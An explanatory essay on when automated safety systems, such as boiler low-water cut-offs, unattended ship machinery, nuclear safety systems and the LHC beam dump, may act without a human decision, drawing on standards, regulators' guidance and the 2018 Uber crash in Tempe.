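# Automated safety systems that act without a human decision when no operator is present

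## The question, its terms and the argument in five premises

An automated safety system is equipment that detects a dangerous condition in a machine and responds to it, for example by shutting off a burner or stopping an engine or vehicle. Many such systems act without waiting for a human decision, and some work where no operator is present. Regulators have accepted them on boilers and in ships' engine rooms for decades. The question is what must be true of the danger, the equipment and the people responsible for it before regulators are right to let a machine take a protective step that nobody on the spot has chosen.

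A factory's steam boiler could lose its feed pump at three in the morning, hours after the last person who knows how to run it went home. With the burner still firing, the water level would fall. In a shell boiler, the usual industrial type, hot gas passes through a furnace and a bank of tubes, heating the water around them. The Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the Safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024) warns British plant owners that if the level drops far enough to expose the furnace or the tubes, the metal overheats and the boiler can fail catastrophically. The association's *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* reports that exploding boilers have killed people.

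When a boiler's water runs low, the safety system could ring a bell in the empty boiler house, telephone somebody, or put out the flame. Engineers chose to put out the flame. Older installations may do this in two steps. At the "first low" water level, the equipment stops the burner but lets it restart automatically once the water has recovered. If the water keeps falling to the "second low" level, the burner goes off and stays off until a person has found the cause, restored the water and restarted the burner by hand.

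The current European standard for this equipment, EN 12953-6, is more direct. Under its scope, as given in iTeh Standards' *Shell Boilers*, a boiler outside its allowable limits must lose its energy supply automatically and stay locked out, "irrespective of the degree of intervention". An owner who hires a night shift must therefore still fit the cut-off.

### The terms

The low-water cut-off is a *protective system*: equipment that detects a dangerous condition and acts to prevent or limit harm, separately from normal control. The feed-water controller, which holds the level near a set point all day, is not one. (The separation can be thinner than it sounds. The Combustion Engineering Association insists on two low-water limiters that are mechanically and electrically independent of each other, but lets a probe that controls the level double as a limiter if it meets the relevant standard.)

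A *trip* is the automatic switch to a shutdown or other protective condition. The *safe state* is the condition the trip is meant to reach, which the designers judged safe in advance. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2016) says its standard for safety systems in process plants is intended to let people trust those systems to "achieve or maintain a safe state". For a gas-fired boiler, the safe state is simply no flame and water over the tubes. A coal or wood boiler is harder to make safe because the fuel already on the grate keeps giving off heat after the trip. Its designers have to consider the "sinking time", which is how long the water takes to fall from the lowest permitted level to the top of the heated surfaces.

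The safe response to a failure is sometimes to keep a machine running. IMCO, the United Nations body that later became the International Maritime Organization (IMO), gave an example in its *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971). If a ship's automatic remote engine control fails, an alarm should sound, and the propeller should keep its speed and direction until somebody takes over locally.

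An *operator* is a person competent and authorised to take the protective decision, on site or at a remote desk, so a site can have people on it but no operator. The Combustion Engineering Association asks that boiler operators complete a training course with an assessment, know the system on that site, and have enough experience to run it safely. A gatehouse guard who has learned to answer one alarm does not qualify. The Association does not allow people whose only job is to monitor alarms to reset a boiler after a *lock-out*, the condition in which equipment stays shut down until a person resets it.

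A protective system can err in two ways. A *false activation* occurs when it acts although there is no danger, such as when a faulty probe causes the burner to shut off under a full boiler. A *missed activation* occurs when it fails to act despite danger, such as when the burner keeps firing while the water level drops. An *override* is a person's power to stop or reverse a protective action.

The usual meaning of "bypass" in process safety is close to the opposite of the one that matters for the empty boiler house. In a refinery or chemical works, a bypass is something people do to the safety system. Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary*, which follows the process-industry standard IEC 61511, defines it as an action or facility that keeps some or all of the safety system from working. It lists override, defeat, disable, force, inhibit and muting as synonyms. EEMUA, an association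 of industrial equipment users, puts override, bypass and inhibit under a single definition. According to Instrumentation Tools, the operator still sees the reading and the alarm during a bypass, but the valve or switch at the end of the chain stays in its normal position and no trip follows. A technician may need a bypass to recalibrate a level probe while the plant is running.

*Maintenance bypass* is the safer term for a technician bypassing the equipment, and *autonomous protective action* for a boiler tripping without a human decision when nobody is there. The same piece of hardware can involve both. For example, an override switch that somebody tapes down and forgets has become a maintenance bypass, however it is labelled.

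### Who starts the action, and what silence means

Designers can divide a protective decision between people and equipment in four ways.

A person may start the action by pressing a stop when the equipment raises an alarm. On some British sites, the trained person on duty only has to press a red button when a red light comes on and then phone the boiler operator, though on those boilers the button only backs up an automatic shutdown.

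Some systems detect the danger and prepare a response but do not act until a person consents. Boilers have a similar requirement for restarting rather than for stopping. Under EN 12953-6, only a manual reset on site can end a lock-out, even if the water level appears normal by then.

A person may have a veto, meaning that the equipment acts unless somebody stops it. The automatic stop on a ship's main engine comes close to this, since IMCO asked for a way for officers to override it from the bridge in an emergency. If the ship would otherwise drift onto rocks, an officer may prefer to keep the engine running even if that ruins it.

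Or the system acts alone, and people find out afterwards. The boiler's low-water limiter belongs here.

These four designs are quite different when a competent operator is in the room. When nobody is there, the only difference that matters is what the system does when it gets no answer. If a person must start the action or consent to it, the system does nothing, the water keeps falling, and the design gives no protection. If a person has only a veto, the system acts autonomously after whatever delay its designers allowed for an objection.

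### Three reasons for letting it act alone

One reason for these systems to act without a human decision is speed. When a ship's engine loses its lubricating oil, even an engineer standing beside it may be too slow to help much. IMCO's *Recommendation Concerning Regulations for Machinery and Electrical Installations* (1975) calls for automatic shut-off of ships' machinery, attended or not, where a failure could lead "rapidly to complete breakdown, damage or explosion". Some nuclear designers go further and do not rely on any human action in the first 30 minutes.

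Sometimes the operator is away. In *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011), Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, reported a significant increase in unmanned boilers and attributed it mainly to more reliable electronic controls. On that explanation, owners chose to take people out of boiler houses because the controls had become good enough to allow it. British guidance now allows up to 72 hours between an operator's visits to the most heavily automated boilers, while the Government of Manitoba requires many steam plants to keep a qualified power engineer in the operating area day and night. An owner who justifies an automatic trip by the operator's absence must therefore be ready to explain the absence too.

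The remaining reason is that the operator is present but incapacitated, such as a pilot who has lost consciousness or an engineer overcome by fumes. IMCO was thinking of the lone engineer when it asked for a way for one person in a machinery space to signal his presence and wellbeing to an attended station. Incapacity is the most awkward of the three cases because a system that wrongly classes a pilot as unconscious takes the controls from someone able to fly, whereas acting on a false reading that a boiler house is empty usually does little harm.

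### The argument

The case for autonomous protective action can now take the form of five premises.

1. Harm will come before a person could prevent it.
2. No competent operator is there to act.
3. The system recognises the danger reliably enough.
4. Its action leaves people safer than inaction would.
5. Accountable people authorised the action beforehand and can review it.

If all five hold, the system may act without waiting for a decision.

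The boiler is about as favourable a case as one could find. The water level may fall to the tubes before the operator can get to the boiler house, and the guard at the gate is not an operator. Two independent limiters monitor the level, and a competent operator tests them, normally every week. Putting out the flame makes people safer and leaves the factory short of steam. A named employer had to carry out a risk assessment before leaving the boiler unattended, and the lock-out keeps the burner off until somebody has come to check what happened.

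The argument depends less on premise 2 than it seems to. The European standard requires the same cut-off on an attended boiler, so the case for that trip would still hold if an operator were present. Likewise, premise 1 covers any danger that develops too fast for a person standing next to it to respond, whether or not anyone is there. Premise 2 matters when an operator on the spot would have had time to act and might have done something better than a trip. In those cases, the argument depends on whether an operator is actually present.

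The words "reliably enough" make premise 3 depend on premise 4, because a detector has to be more reliable when its mistakes do more harm. A detector with fairly frequent false activations is good enough if each one only loses a morning's steam, but the same detector may be dangerous if it stops a ship's engine in a narrow channel. No single reliability figure could therefore settle premise 3 for boilers, ships and aircraft.

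Premise 5 differs in kind from the others, since an unauthorised trip would cool the boiler just as well. It is included because somebody has to answer for the level at which the flame goes out. An automatic trip still depends on a human decision, made earlier, when somebody chose that level and somebody else approved the design. The Combustion Engineering Association expects an owner who plans to supervise a boiler less closely to review its design and risk assessment first. Similarly, IMCO wanted a ship to show in its initial operation that its essential equipment was reliable before the maritime authority agreed that the engine room could be left unattended.

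### Why an empty room is not enough

The argument depends on premise 1 as well as on the operator's absence. If the danger is slow enough for somebody to come, the system should call them instead of acting on its own.

For example, IMCO asked for an alarm in unattended engine rooms when liquid in the bilge, the lowest part of a ship's hull, gathers unusually fast or stands abnormally high. It wanted the wells that collect the water to be large enough, in general, to hold more than the normal drainage of the longest unattended period. It also wanted the controls of the sea valves placed so that a person would have time to reach and operate them. All three measures give a person time to arrive, and IMCO did not ask for valves that close themselves.

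The same document specified an alarm for any fault needing attention and reserved automatic shutdown for serious malfunctions, such as low boiler water or the loss of lubricating oil. EN 12953-6 similarly distinguishes two kinds of device. A monitoring device draws attention to a reading that has left its normal range but not reached the limit. A limiter cuts off the energy at the limit and locks it out.

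A system can call people automatically and take a further step if they do not come. A United States rule for ships, reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires the crew to acknowledge an alarm at the engineering control centre within the time an engineer would need to get there from the machinery spaces or the engineers' cabins. If nobody does, a further alarm calls for assistance while the engine keeps running.

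Tripping whenever the place is empty can cause problems of its own. The Combustion Engineering Association counts the loss of steam to whatever process depends on it among the risks that owners must weigh, and a ship without propulsion is in some danger. There is still some reason to trip when nobody is present, because a slow danger that nobody answers eventually becomes urgent, and premise 1 is then true again. It is therefore sensible for the system to call someone first and trip if nobody answers in time.

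### The test of 1971

IMCO's assembly adopted its recommendation on 12 October 1971, as Resolution A.211(VII), because ships were becoming more automated and their engine rooms needed protection, above all against fire and flooding. In 1975 the assembly replaced it with a broader recommendation and asked for the rules to be redrafted for inclusion in SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. SOLAS amendments with requirements for periodically unattended machinery spaces took effect in September 1984.

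The 1971 text treated a machinery space as unattended when automatic equipment had to replace a watchkeeper's use of sight, smell, touch and hearing to notice trouble starting. An engineer in an adjacent control room made the space attended only if he could see effectively into it and the crew physically inspected the machinery at reasonable intervals. IMCO wanted the equipment to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that removing the watchkeeper from the engine room left the ship no less safe than before.

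This standard is modest and usable, and requires only that an unattended engine room be no less safe than the same room with a watchkeeper in it. It is also hard to check, because doing so requires some idea of how much the watchkeeper contributes to safety, and a good watchkeeper notices things that nobody thought to fit a sensor for. IMCO gave no figure for that contribution.

The recommendation had less need of one than a designer of crewless ships would, because it proposed to empty only the engine room. It assumed that qualified people were available to answer the alarms. It also told governments to make sure that each ship carried enough of them to return to manned operation if an essential alarm, control or instrument failed.

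## When there is too little time for a person to act

Premise 1, that harm will come before a person could prevent it, depends on two lengths of time. *Process safety time* is the time from the start of a dangerous deviation to the harm, if nobody and nothing intervenes. *Operator response time* is the time a person needs to notice the trouble, reach the controls, diagnose it, decide and act. If operator response time is longer than process safety time, even an engineer who answers every alarm promptly can arrive too late.

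It is not enough for the operator's time to be the shorter of the two, because a protective action takes time to work. A fuel valve has to close, for instance, and the furnace has to stop heating the metal. The designer's estimates may also be wrong, so there has to be a margin. The latest moment at which anyone or anything can start the protective action is therefore:

*latest moment = time of harm − time the action takes − margin*

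*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) divides an automatic response into five parts: detecting the fault, evaluating it, sending a signal, moving a valve or switch, and waiting for the plant to reach the protected condition. The first three must finish early enough to leave time for the last two.

The calculation also has to be for one specific harm, because a single fault may cause several at different times. In a boiler, for example, the deadline for acting is earlier if the aim is to keep the metal from overheating than if it is only to prevent an explosion.

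### A boiler with twelve minutes

Suppose that a boiler's feed pump fails at minute 0 and that the falling water would lead to damage at minute 12. Shutting the boiler down takes 1 minute, and the designer wants a margin of 2. The latest moment is 12 − 1 − 2, or minute 9. (These figures are only for illustration.)

An operator hears the alarm and reaches the boiler house at minute 7. He needs 3 minutes to diagnose the fault and 1 to press the stop, so he finishes at minute 11. The shutdown takes another minute and ends at minute 12, just as the damage begins. The system must therefore act at minute 9, while the operator is still reading the gauges, so Premise 1 holds even though he reached the boiler house.

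For the operator's action to be enough, he has to finish by the latest moment. Several changes would achieve that, at least on paper.

| Change to the example | Latest moment | Operator finishes | Is the operator in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Minute 9 | Minute 11 | No |
| He arrives at minute 5 | Minute 9 | Minute 9 | Only just |
| A clearer display cuts diagnosis to 1 minute | Minute 9 | Minute 9 | Only just |
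| A larger water reserve delays damage to minute 14 | Minute 11 | Minute 11 | Only just |
| He arrives at minute 5 and damage comes at minute 14 | Minute 11 | Minute 9 | Yes, with 2 minutes over |
| The designer drops the margin | Minute 11 | Minute 11 | Only if every estimate is exact |

An owner can give the operator more time to act by stationing staff closer, installing better instruments or using a bigger boiler. Dropping the margin does not add time, because it changes neither the boiler nor the operator.

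A low-water limiter responds to the water level, not elapsed time, so the designer has to convert the latest moment for a trip into a height. Suppose the water starts 120 mm above the tubes and falls by 10 mm a minute, with damage when it reaches them. If the latest moment is minute 9, the limiter should trip when the water is 30 mm above the tubes.

Setting the trip for the fastest fault leaves the operator less time to act in all the slower ones. A burst pipe might drain the boiler twice as fast as a pump failure would. The water would then reach the 30 mm mark at minute 4½ and the tubes at minute 6, which leaves half a minute of margin after the shutdown. To keep the full 2 minutes, the designer would have to raise the trip to 60 mm. But when only the pump has failed, the water reaches 60 mm at minute 6, before the original operator has arrived.

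### The nuclear rule

Nuclear regulators limit the designer's discretion in making this comparison. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the rule that safety systems should work without human help for roughly the first 30 minutes.

ONR derives this from two of its published principles. Under ESS.8, a safety system should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that take less than 30 minutes, and nobody should then have to intervene for it to do its job. Under ESS.9, if the system will eventually need a person's help, the plant's owner should demonstrate that it can run unaided for long enough, which a supporting paragraph sets at approximately 30 minutes. A cooling pump that starts by itself would satisfy ESS.8, but the design would fall short of ESS.9 if the pump's tank ran dry after ten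 minutes and somebody had to open a valve to refill it.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) has a similar reference level for existing reactors, which ONR quotes. Operators should not need to start a safety system within 30 minutes of the initiating event. WENRA allows a design to include earlier operator actions if they are justified and covered by clear written procedures that staff practise regularly in a full simulator.

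In guidance that ONR also quotes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests that a conservative analysis might not count on any operator action in the control room for the first 30 minutes, or elsewhere in the plant for the first 60. Both figures are examples, and the IAEA expects the analyst to justify the timing for the particular reactor.

ONR has not adopted the 60-minute figure in its own principles, and warns that it may be too short. When the control room sends somebody out to turn a valve, ONR wants at least 30 minutes allowed for detection and diagnosis, plus time to pass on the message, reach the valve and turn it. If those last three steps took 5, 15 and 20 minutes, the valve would be turned at minute 70.

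### When the clock starts

WENRA's 30 minutes begin with the initiating event, such as a pipe breaking. ONR's begin when the operators receive an indication that the plant needs its safety system. (The supporting paragraph in ONR's principles counts from "the start of the safety system initiation", but an appendix to the guide tells analysts to use the indication.)

ONR points out that the event and the indication often come at much the same time. When the indication comes later, ONR's rule is stricter because it counts from the indication, while WENRA's counts from the event. If the instruments take ten minutes to reveal a slow leak, WENRA's period ends at minute 30 and ONR's at minute 40, so ONR's rule requires the equipment to work without operator action for ten minutes longer. ONR's starting point seems better for a rule about people, since nobody can start diagnosing a fault before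 knowing that there is one.

The appendix then sets out a timeline for any action that the safety analysis expects of the operators. The analyst estimates when they will be ready to act, after noticing and diagnosing the problem. The analysis must assume that they start then or when the 30 minutes are up, whichever is later. They must complete the action before the last time at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition.

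Suppose a crew would be ready 12 minutes after the alarm and would need 5 more to start a cooling system by hand. They would probably finish at minute 17, but the analyst has to assume they finish at minute 35. If the cooling must start by minute 25, the designer has to automate it, even though the crew would probably have started it with eight minutes to spare.

The nuclear rule therefore goes further than premise 1. The premise covers harm that comes before a person *could* prevent it, but ONR also wants automatic action in cases where a person very likely could. There is a good reason for this, since people approve a trip long before the fault, without knowing who will be on duty or how tired that person will be. Premise 1 would be more useful if it said that harm will come before a person could be *relied on* to prevent it.

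During the 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system themselves if they see the need before it starts automatically, and may step in if it fails to work properly. ONR does not want them to be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly. The 30 minutes do not restart each time something new happens. Once the crew has had that time to understand the event, the owner only has to show that there is enough time for each later task.

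### Where the rule gives way

ONR uses the 30-minute figure in design basis analysis, which makes cautious assumptions to check that the plant can withstand the faults its designers have to plan for. It does not use the figure in probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely different accidents are from the analyst's best estimate of each quantity.

That exemption makes sense because deliberate pessimism, though useful for sizing a water tank, distorts a comparison of risks. If crews usually deal with a fault in ten minutes but the analyst assumes they do nothing for thirty, the fault will look more dangerous than it is, and the owner may spend money on it that would have done more good elsewhere.

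The rule also does not apply to severe accidents, which are worse than those the plant's designers had to plan for. Operators know such accidents only from exercises and perhaps some sessions on simulators with limited models, so ONR tells inspectors to treat any claim that operators will act early with "considerable caution".

ONR accepts that the 30-minute rule may be of limited value at simpler plants. A power reactor can go wrong in many ways and the diagnosis may be difficult, so the crew needs time to think. A crane driver is already at the controls, few things can go wrong, and the driver can tell when one has. The right response is always to stop the crane. ONR would let the owner claim in a safety case that the driver can react in much less than 30 minutes. At some nuclear chemical plants, the staff may only need to make the process safe and leave, or simply leave, which can also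 be quicker. The owner has to argue for the shorter time in each case.

Owners of older nuclear plants may also depart from the rule, but they must show why automating the action is not reasonably practicable. The alarm must be unmistakable, the action must be simple, and staff need regular training in it.

### Is thirty minutes arbitrary?

ONR says in the appendix that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need.

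ONR replies that such an analysis would give a different answer for every fault, and would depend on the plant's design, how people run it and what support they have. ONR uses the fixed period to make designers provide safety systems large enough that nobody has to act in a hurry. It assumes that operators are most likely to make a mistake just after an event begins, when they may be under stress and facing many alarms without yet understanding the situation. The risk falls as they get more time to think.

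This is a good argument for having some fixed period, but it would justify 20 or 45 minutes equally well. The arbitrary figure is tolerable because it is only a minimum. If the analysis shows that a crew needs 40 minutes, the owner has to use 40. The rule is more likely to err by making designers automate something that people would have done well, which costs money and adds equipment that can fail. ONR's exceptions for cranes and simple plants limit this unnecessary automation.

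Half an hour does not guarantee a correct decision either. ONR reminds its inspectors that time is never the only influence on how operators perform and may not be the main one. A poorly trained crew with a confusing display could still make the wrong decision after more than half an hour.

### Alarms in process plants

Refineries and chemical works use an approach closer to the boiler calculation than to the nuclear rule. ISA-18.2, the American standard for managing alarms, has engineers consider how long an operator has to respond to each alarm before the consequence occurs. The time allowed therefore depends on the hazard, so two alarms on the same screen can have very different deadlines.

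An automatic safety trip does not depend on the operator responding in time. *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (Tantawy, Erradi and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated chemical reactor whose contents give off heat. If the coolant valve closes, the reactor can overheat. In the paper's hazard study, the possible toll is ten or more deaths, and there is no other independent layer of protection. IEC 61511 requires the safety function to be independent of normal control, so the safety system has its own temperature sensor, logic and shutdown valves. It closes the reactor's inlet and outlet when the temperature is too high.

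The operators' screens have no direct connection to that safety system, which the paper describes as normal industrial practice. An operator who sees the temperature rising can try to prevent a trip and save the batch by restoring the coolant. If he is at lunch and the coolant is not restored, the system trips automatically.

### A beam that must leave within a millisecond

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, there is no point in calculating how much time to allow an operator to respond. What accelerator engineers call *machine protection* is mainly meant to save the equipment, since one bad accident could stop the machine for years. *Machine Protection, Interlocks and Availability* (2017) gives the energy stored in each of the two beams as 362 megajoules.

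The fastest failure that the active protection has to catch is a loss of power to certain magnets beside the experiments, which might happen in a thunderstorm. According to *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (Schmidt, 2016), the magnets' field fades gradually and has dropped by only about 0.035 per cent after the beam has gone round the ring ten times. That is already enough to push the beam sideways by 1.4 standard deviations of its spread.

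The beam completes ten laps in less than a millisecond. After 10 milliseconds it would have moved by 14 beam widths. The nearest collimators, the blocks that line its path, typically stand about 6 widths away. Without protection, the beam would destroy the entire collimation system. Schmidt considers such a failure quite likely at some point in the machine's life.

CERN therefore designed the protection to detect the fault and remove the beam in under 1 millisecond. One detector monitors the magnet current for changes of about one part in ten thousand. More than 3,600 others around the ring detect stray particles, and any one of them can trigger the magnets that send the beam into a block built to absorb it. The extraction is over within three laps of detection, or about a quarter of a millisecond.

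Some failures happen too fast for any active system to stop. *Kicker* magnets push the beam into or out of the ring in a single pass, and if one misfires, the particles may hit something within a few nanoseconds to tens of microseconds. CERN therefore places absorbers where the misdirected beam would go. Sakharov states the general condition that protection has to be passive, like a shield or an absorber, if the time available is shorter than the fastest achievable response.

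Premise 1 therefore also needs a lower limit, because a shortage of time supports an automatic trip only if the trip is quick enough. When a kicker misfires, the premise is true because no person could act in time, but an automatic response would also be too slow.

The same accelerator also has slow faults. Its superconducting magnets have so little electrical resistance that after a power failure the field can take many hours to fade. Sakharov notes that slower failures allow more complicated diagnosis and control. The machine therefore needs different response times for different faults, and the need to respond to some within a millisecond does not show that people are too slow to handle the rest.

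### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. As a result, it did not calculate that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

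Uber's software then delayed braking for one second. The company had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard and the operator could take control, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

After that second, the car was supposed to brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

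The latest moment to brake can be calculated here too. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. From 44 mph it would have stopped in about 21 metres, a distance it covered in roughly 1.1 seconds at that speed. Full braking therefore had to begin about 1.1 seconds before impact for the car to stop short of Herzberg. The system registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have left a person who had not already seen her about a tenth of a second to see her and brake fully.

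An automatic system still had some time to act. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The braking came on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations it slowed the car enough for her to get clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so 17 out of 20 is probably too high. But when Thatcham Research, a British research body, recreated the situation on a track with a dummy and a standard car of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

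An attentive operator might have been able to prevent the crash. The NTSB found that such an operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Premise 1, at least in its original form, was therefore false over the full 5.6 seconds. Uber's mistake was to hold back the brakes in the last second so that the operator could act, when an attentive operator would already have acted and an inattentive one had too little time to respond.

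Uber also relied on its operator to notice when the automation failed. The NTSB reviewed research on people who supervise automation and concluded that they are very poor at noticing failures, and worse when failures are rare. This favours the stricter reading of premise 1, because even when an operator could have acted in time, Uber could not rely on them to do so.

*Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) summarises a meeting of 30 specialists who saw the same problem in other incidents. They said that when a person suddenly has to take over from an autonomous system, there is often not enough time to react. This is expert opinion, and the proceedings don't report how often it happens.

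After the crash, Uber phased out the one-second delay, let its system brake even when braking could only soften the impact, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019), which would have been ample time if the claim is right.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it also put back the second operator it had removed from each car about five months before the crash. It added a camera that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

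## How a system can tell that no operator is present

Every protective system has to infer Premise 2, that no competent operator is there to act, from signals such as the position of a switch or a button that nobody has pressed. The camera that Uber put in its test cars, for example, can detect that a driver has looked away from the road, but not whether a driver who is looking at the road has understood what is on it.

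An unanswered alarm can have at least four explanations. The operator may be absent. He may be at his post but incapacitated. He may be well but busy, may not have heard the alarm, or may have chosen not to answer. Or he may be answering from a remote desk over a link that has failed. The alarm panel registers no response in each case, although an absent operator needs a phone call, an incapacitated one needs an ambulance, and a busy one may need to be left alone.

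### Degrees of attendance

Absence is also a matter of degree. The Combustion Engineering Association describes five levels of supervision for steam boilers.

| Level | Where the operator is | Who else responds | What the boiler needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local control and alarms | Beside the boiler, within sight and earshot of the alarms | Nobody | Can be very basic controls |
| Fail safe and alarm | On site, able to reach the boiler house within 5 minutes | Nobody | Automatic safe shutdown after any malfunction |
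| Automatic shutdown on limiters | Visits at least daily | A trained person, always on site | Automatic safe shutdown |
| Remotely monitored fail safe | Visits at least every 24 hours | A trained person at a monitoring centre | Advanced controls, including high-integrity water-level probes |
| Remotely continuously monitored | Visits at least every 72 hours | A trained person at a monitoring centre | The same, plus automatic checks of water chemistry at least every 24 hours |

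An undated summary on the Combustion Engineering Association's website allows the on-site operator seven minutes instead of five, and requires him to stay within earshot of the alarms. The 2024 guidance is the better authority, and the two-minute difference can matter. In the earlier example of a boiler with twelve minutes between pump failure and damage, an operator who arrived at minute 5 was only just in time, and one who arrived at minute 7 finished two minutes late.

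Neither text is law, but according to the Combustion Engineering Association's *CEA Guidance Documents*, an owner who follows the guidance will normally have done enough to meet the relevant safety duties.

The association calls a boiler "manned" if an operator is on site while it runs, whether at the gauges or on the far side of the yard. For premise 2, it is more useful to know how soon a competent person could act.

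The 24 and 72 hours are intervals between inspections, not time limits for responding to an alarm. The inspections are meant to catch problems that develop too slowly to trip a safety device. If the water runs low, the limiter puts out the flame at once, and the person at the monitoring centre confirms the shutdown and calls the operator. The owner's risk assessment may also set how quickly the operator must arrive.

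Poor water quality is one such problem, because dissolved solids and scale build up inside a boiler and can make it overheat. Bosch's *Requirements for operation of high-pressure boiler systems without constant supervision* (2024) rates all the company's shell boilers for up to 72 hours without supervision, provided that instruments measure the hardness or conductivity of the incoming water. The supply to the feed tank must stop if the reading is out of limits. The owner also needs instruments to detect oil, acid or seawater where these could get into the returning condensate.

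Bosch also recommends automating the blowdown, which drains some of the water to remove solids. On a manual system, someone may have to open the valve several times a day. An owner who removes the attendant therefore has to replace the attendant's routine work as well as their response to emergencies.

How often an operator checks a boiler depends on its equipment. On the simplest boilers in the Combustion Engineering Association's guidance, an operator tests the low-water devices every shift, or daily if the boiler runs continuously, and also tests them each week by letting the water level fall. Boilers with high-integrity probes fitted directly to them need only the weekly test. "High-integrity" means that a single fault does not disable the protection. The operator also clears the gauge glasses, which show the water level, by hand once a shift on the simplest boilers and once every three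 days on the most automated.

The association says the 72-hour arrangement is extremely rare, because the equipment is expensive and risk assessments tend to reveal unforeseen problems. The same boiler can also move between levels within a week. It needs an operator beside it during start-up, may need only daily visits during production, and may be safe to leave unattended for a weekend if the factory is idle and somebody monitors the alarms. Some highly automated boilers keep a full-time operator because the factory depends on an uninterrupted supply of steam.

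American ship rules also define levels of attendance for machinery. According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal regulations, "minimally attended" machinery has central controls but still needs someone to watch it. "Periodically unattended" machinery can regulate and monitor itself, and its systems must act automatically until the crew can take over.

### When the link fails

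A remote operator counts as present only while the communication link works. The simplest remote alarm is an auto-dialler, which phones someone when a boiler develops a fault. If the phone line fails, that person gets no call, just as when the boiler is running normally.

The Combustion Engineering Association does not accept an auto-dialler as a robust way to monitor a boiler unless it has some protection against a dead line. This protection might test the line, act when the line fails, or let somebody check the boiler and shut it down remotely. The association also wants the boiler's current status to be visible at the remote location. In a gatehouse, this may be just a green light that means "no fault", so that the guard can notice if it goes out.

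If a boiler with daily visits loses its link to the monitoring centre, the monitoring system must sound an alarm. On a boiler with visits up to 72 hours apart, the burner must also shut down automatically. The association does not explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that the owner depends more on the monitoring centre when visits can be further apart, so losing contact removes more of the protection.

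On ships, by contrast, the regulations in the eCFR require a failed remote propulsion control to keep the ship's speed and direction of thrust until somebody takes over locally or trips the engine by hand, much as IMCO recommended in 1971. The regulations also set a general principle that automatic controls and alarms should fail "to the least critical consequence". A lost link is good evidence that the remote operator cannot act, but not that the machine is in danger, so the machine should stop only if stopping is safer than continuing.

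### Switches, timers and cameras

An attendance switch is about the simplest way to tell a system that the operator has left. The engineer turns it when he leaves the control room, and alarms then go to his cabin instead. But the switch shows only how it was last set, so if he forgets to turn it, the alarms will still sound in the empty control room.

Procedures can help by having people declare their absence, so that the equipment does not have to infer it. CustomsMobile's *Additional requirements for periodically unattended machinery plants* reprints an American rule that requires the crew to complete and log a checklist before leaving a ship's machinery unattended. They confirm that somebody has done the day's routine maintenance, that they have minimised fire and flooding hazards, and that the plant is fit to run alone.

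A timer can detect an absence that nobody declared. Under the American rule on unanswered engine-room alarms, described earlier, a second alarm calls for assistance if no engineer acknowledges the first in time. The first alarm sounds in the engineers' accommodation as well as the control centre, so the time allowed depends on the ship's layout. If the walk from the farthest cabin takes four minutes, a two-minute timer would call for help almost every time an engineer had to get out of bed. The second alarm also sounds if the alarm system loses its normal power supply, so that the crew do not assume a dead panel means there are no faults.

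This timer starts only after a fault has raised an alarm, so an engineer who collapsed while the machinery was running well could lie undiscovered until something broke. The eCFR regulations therefore also require a personnel alarm, which sounds on the bridge if the engineer does not routinely acknowledge it.

Some American towing vessels must have a similar device for the person steering. eCFR's *Pilothouse alerter system* requires the master or mate to do something at least every ten minutes to reset a timer. If he misses a reset and does not acknowledge the alarm, the system must notify another crew member within 30 seconds. The rule applies to vessels over 65 feet long with overnight accommodation and alternating watches, while they are moving barges. A vessel with a second person in the pilothouse does not need the device.

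If the pilot collapsed just after a reset, about ten and a half minutes could pass before anyone else knew. At 6 knots, the tow would travel slightly more than a nautical mile in that time. The owner may choose a shorter interval, but the pilot then has to answer the alarm more often.

The owner can reduce the nuisance by letting rudder or throttle movements reset the timer, or by fitting a motion detector. Both are easier on a busy pilot than a button. A motion detector is weaker evidence that somebody is running the vessel than a deliberate throttle change is, because it may respond to anyone who walks in.

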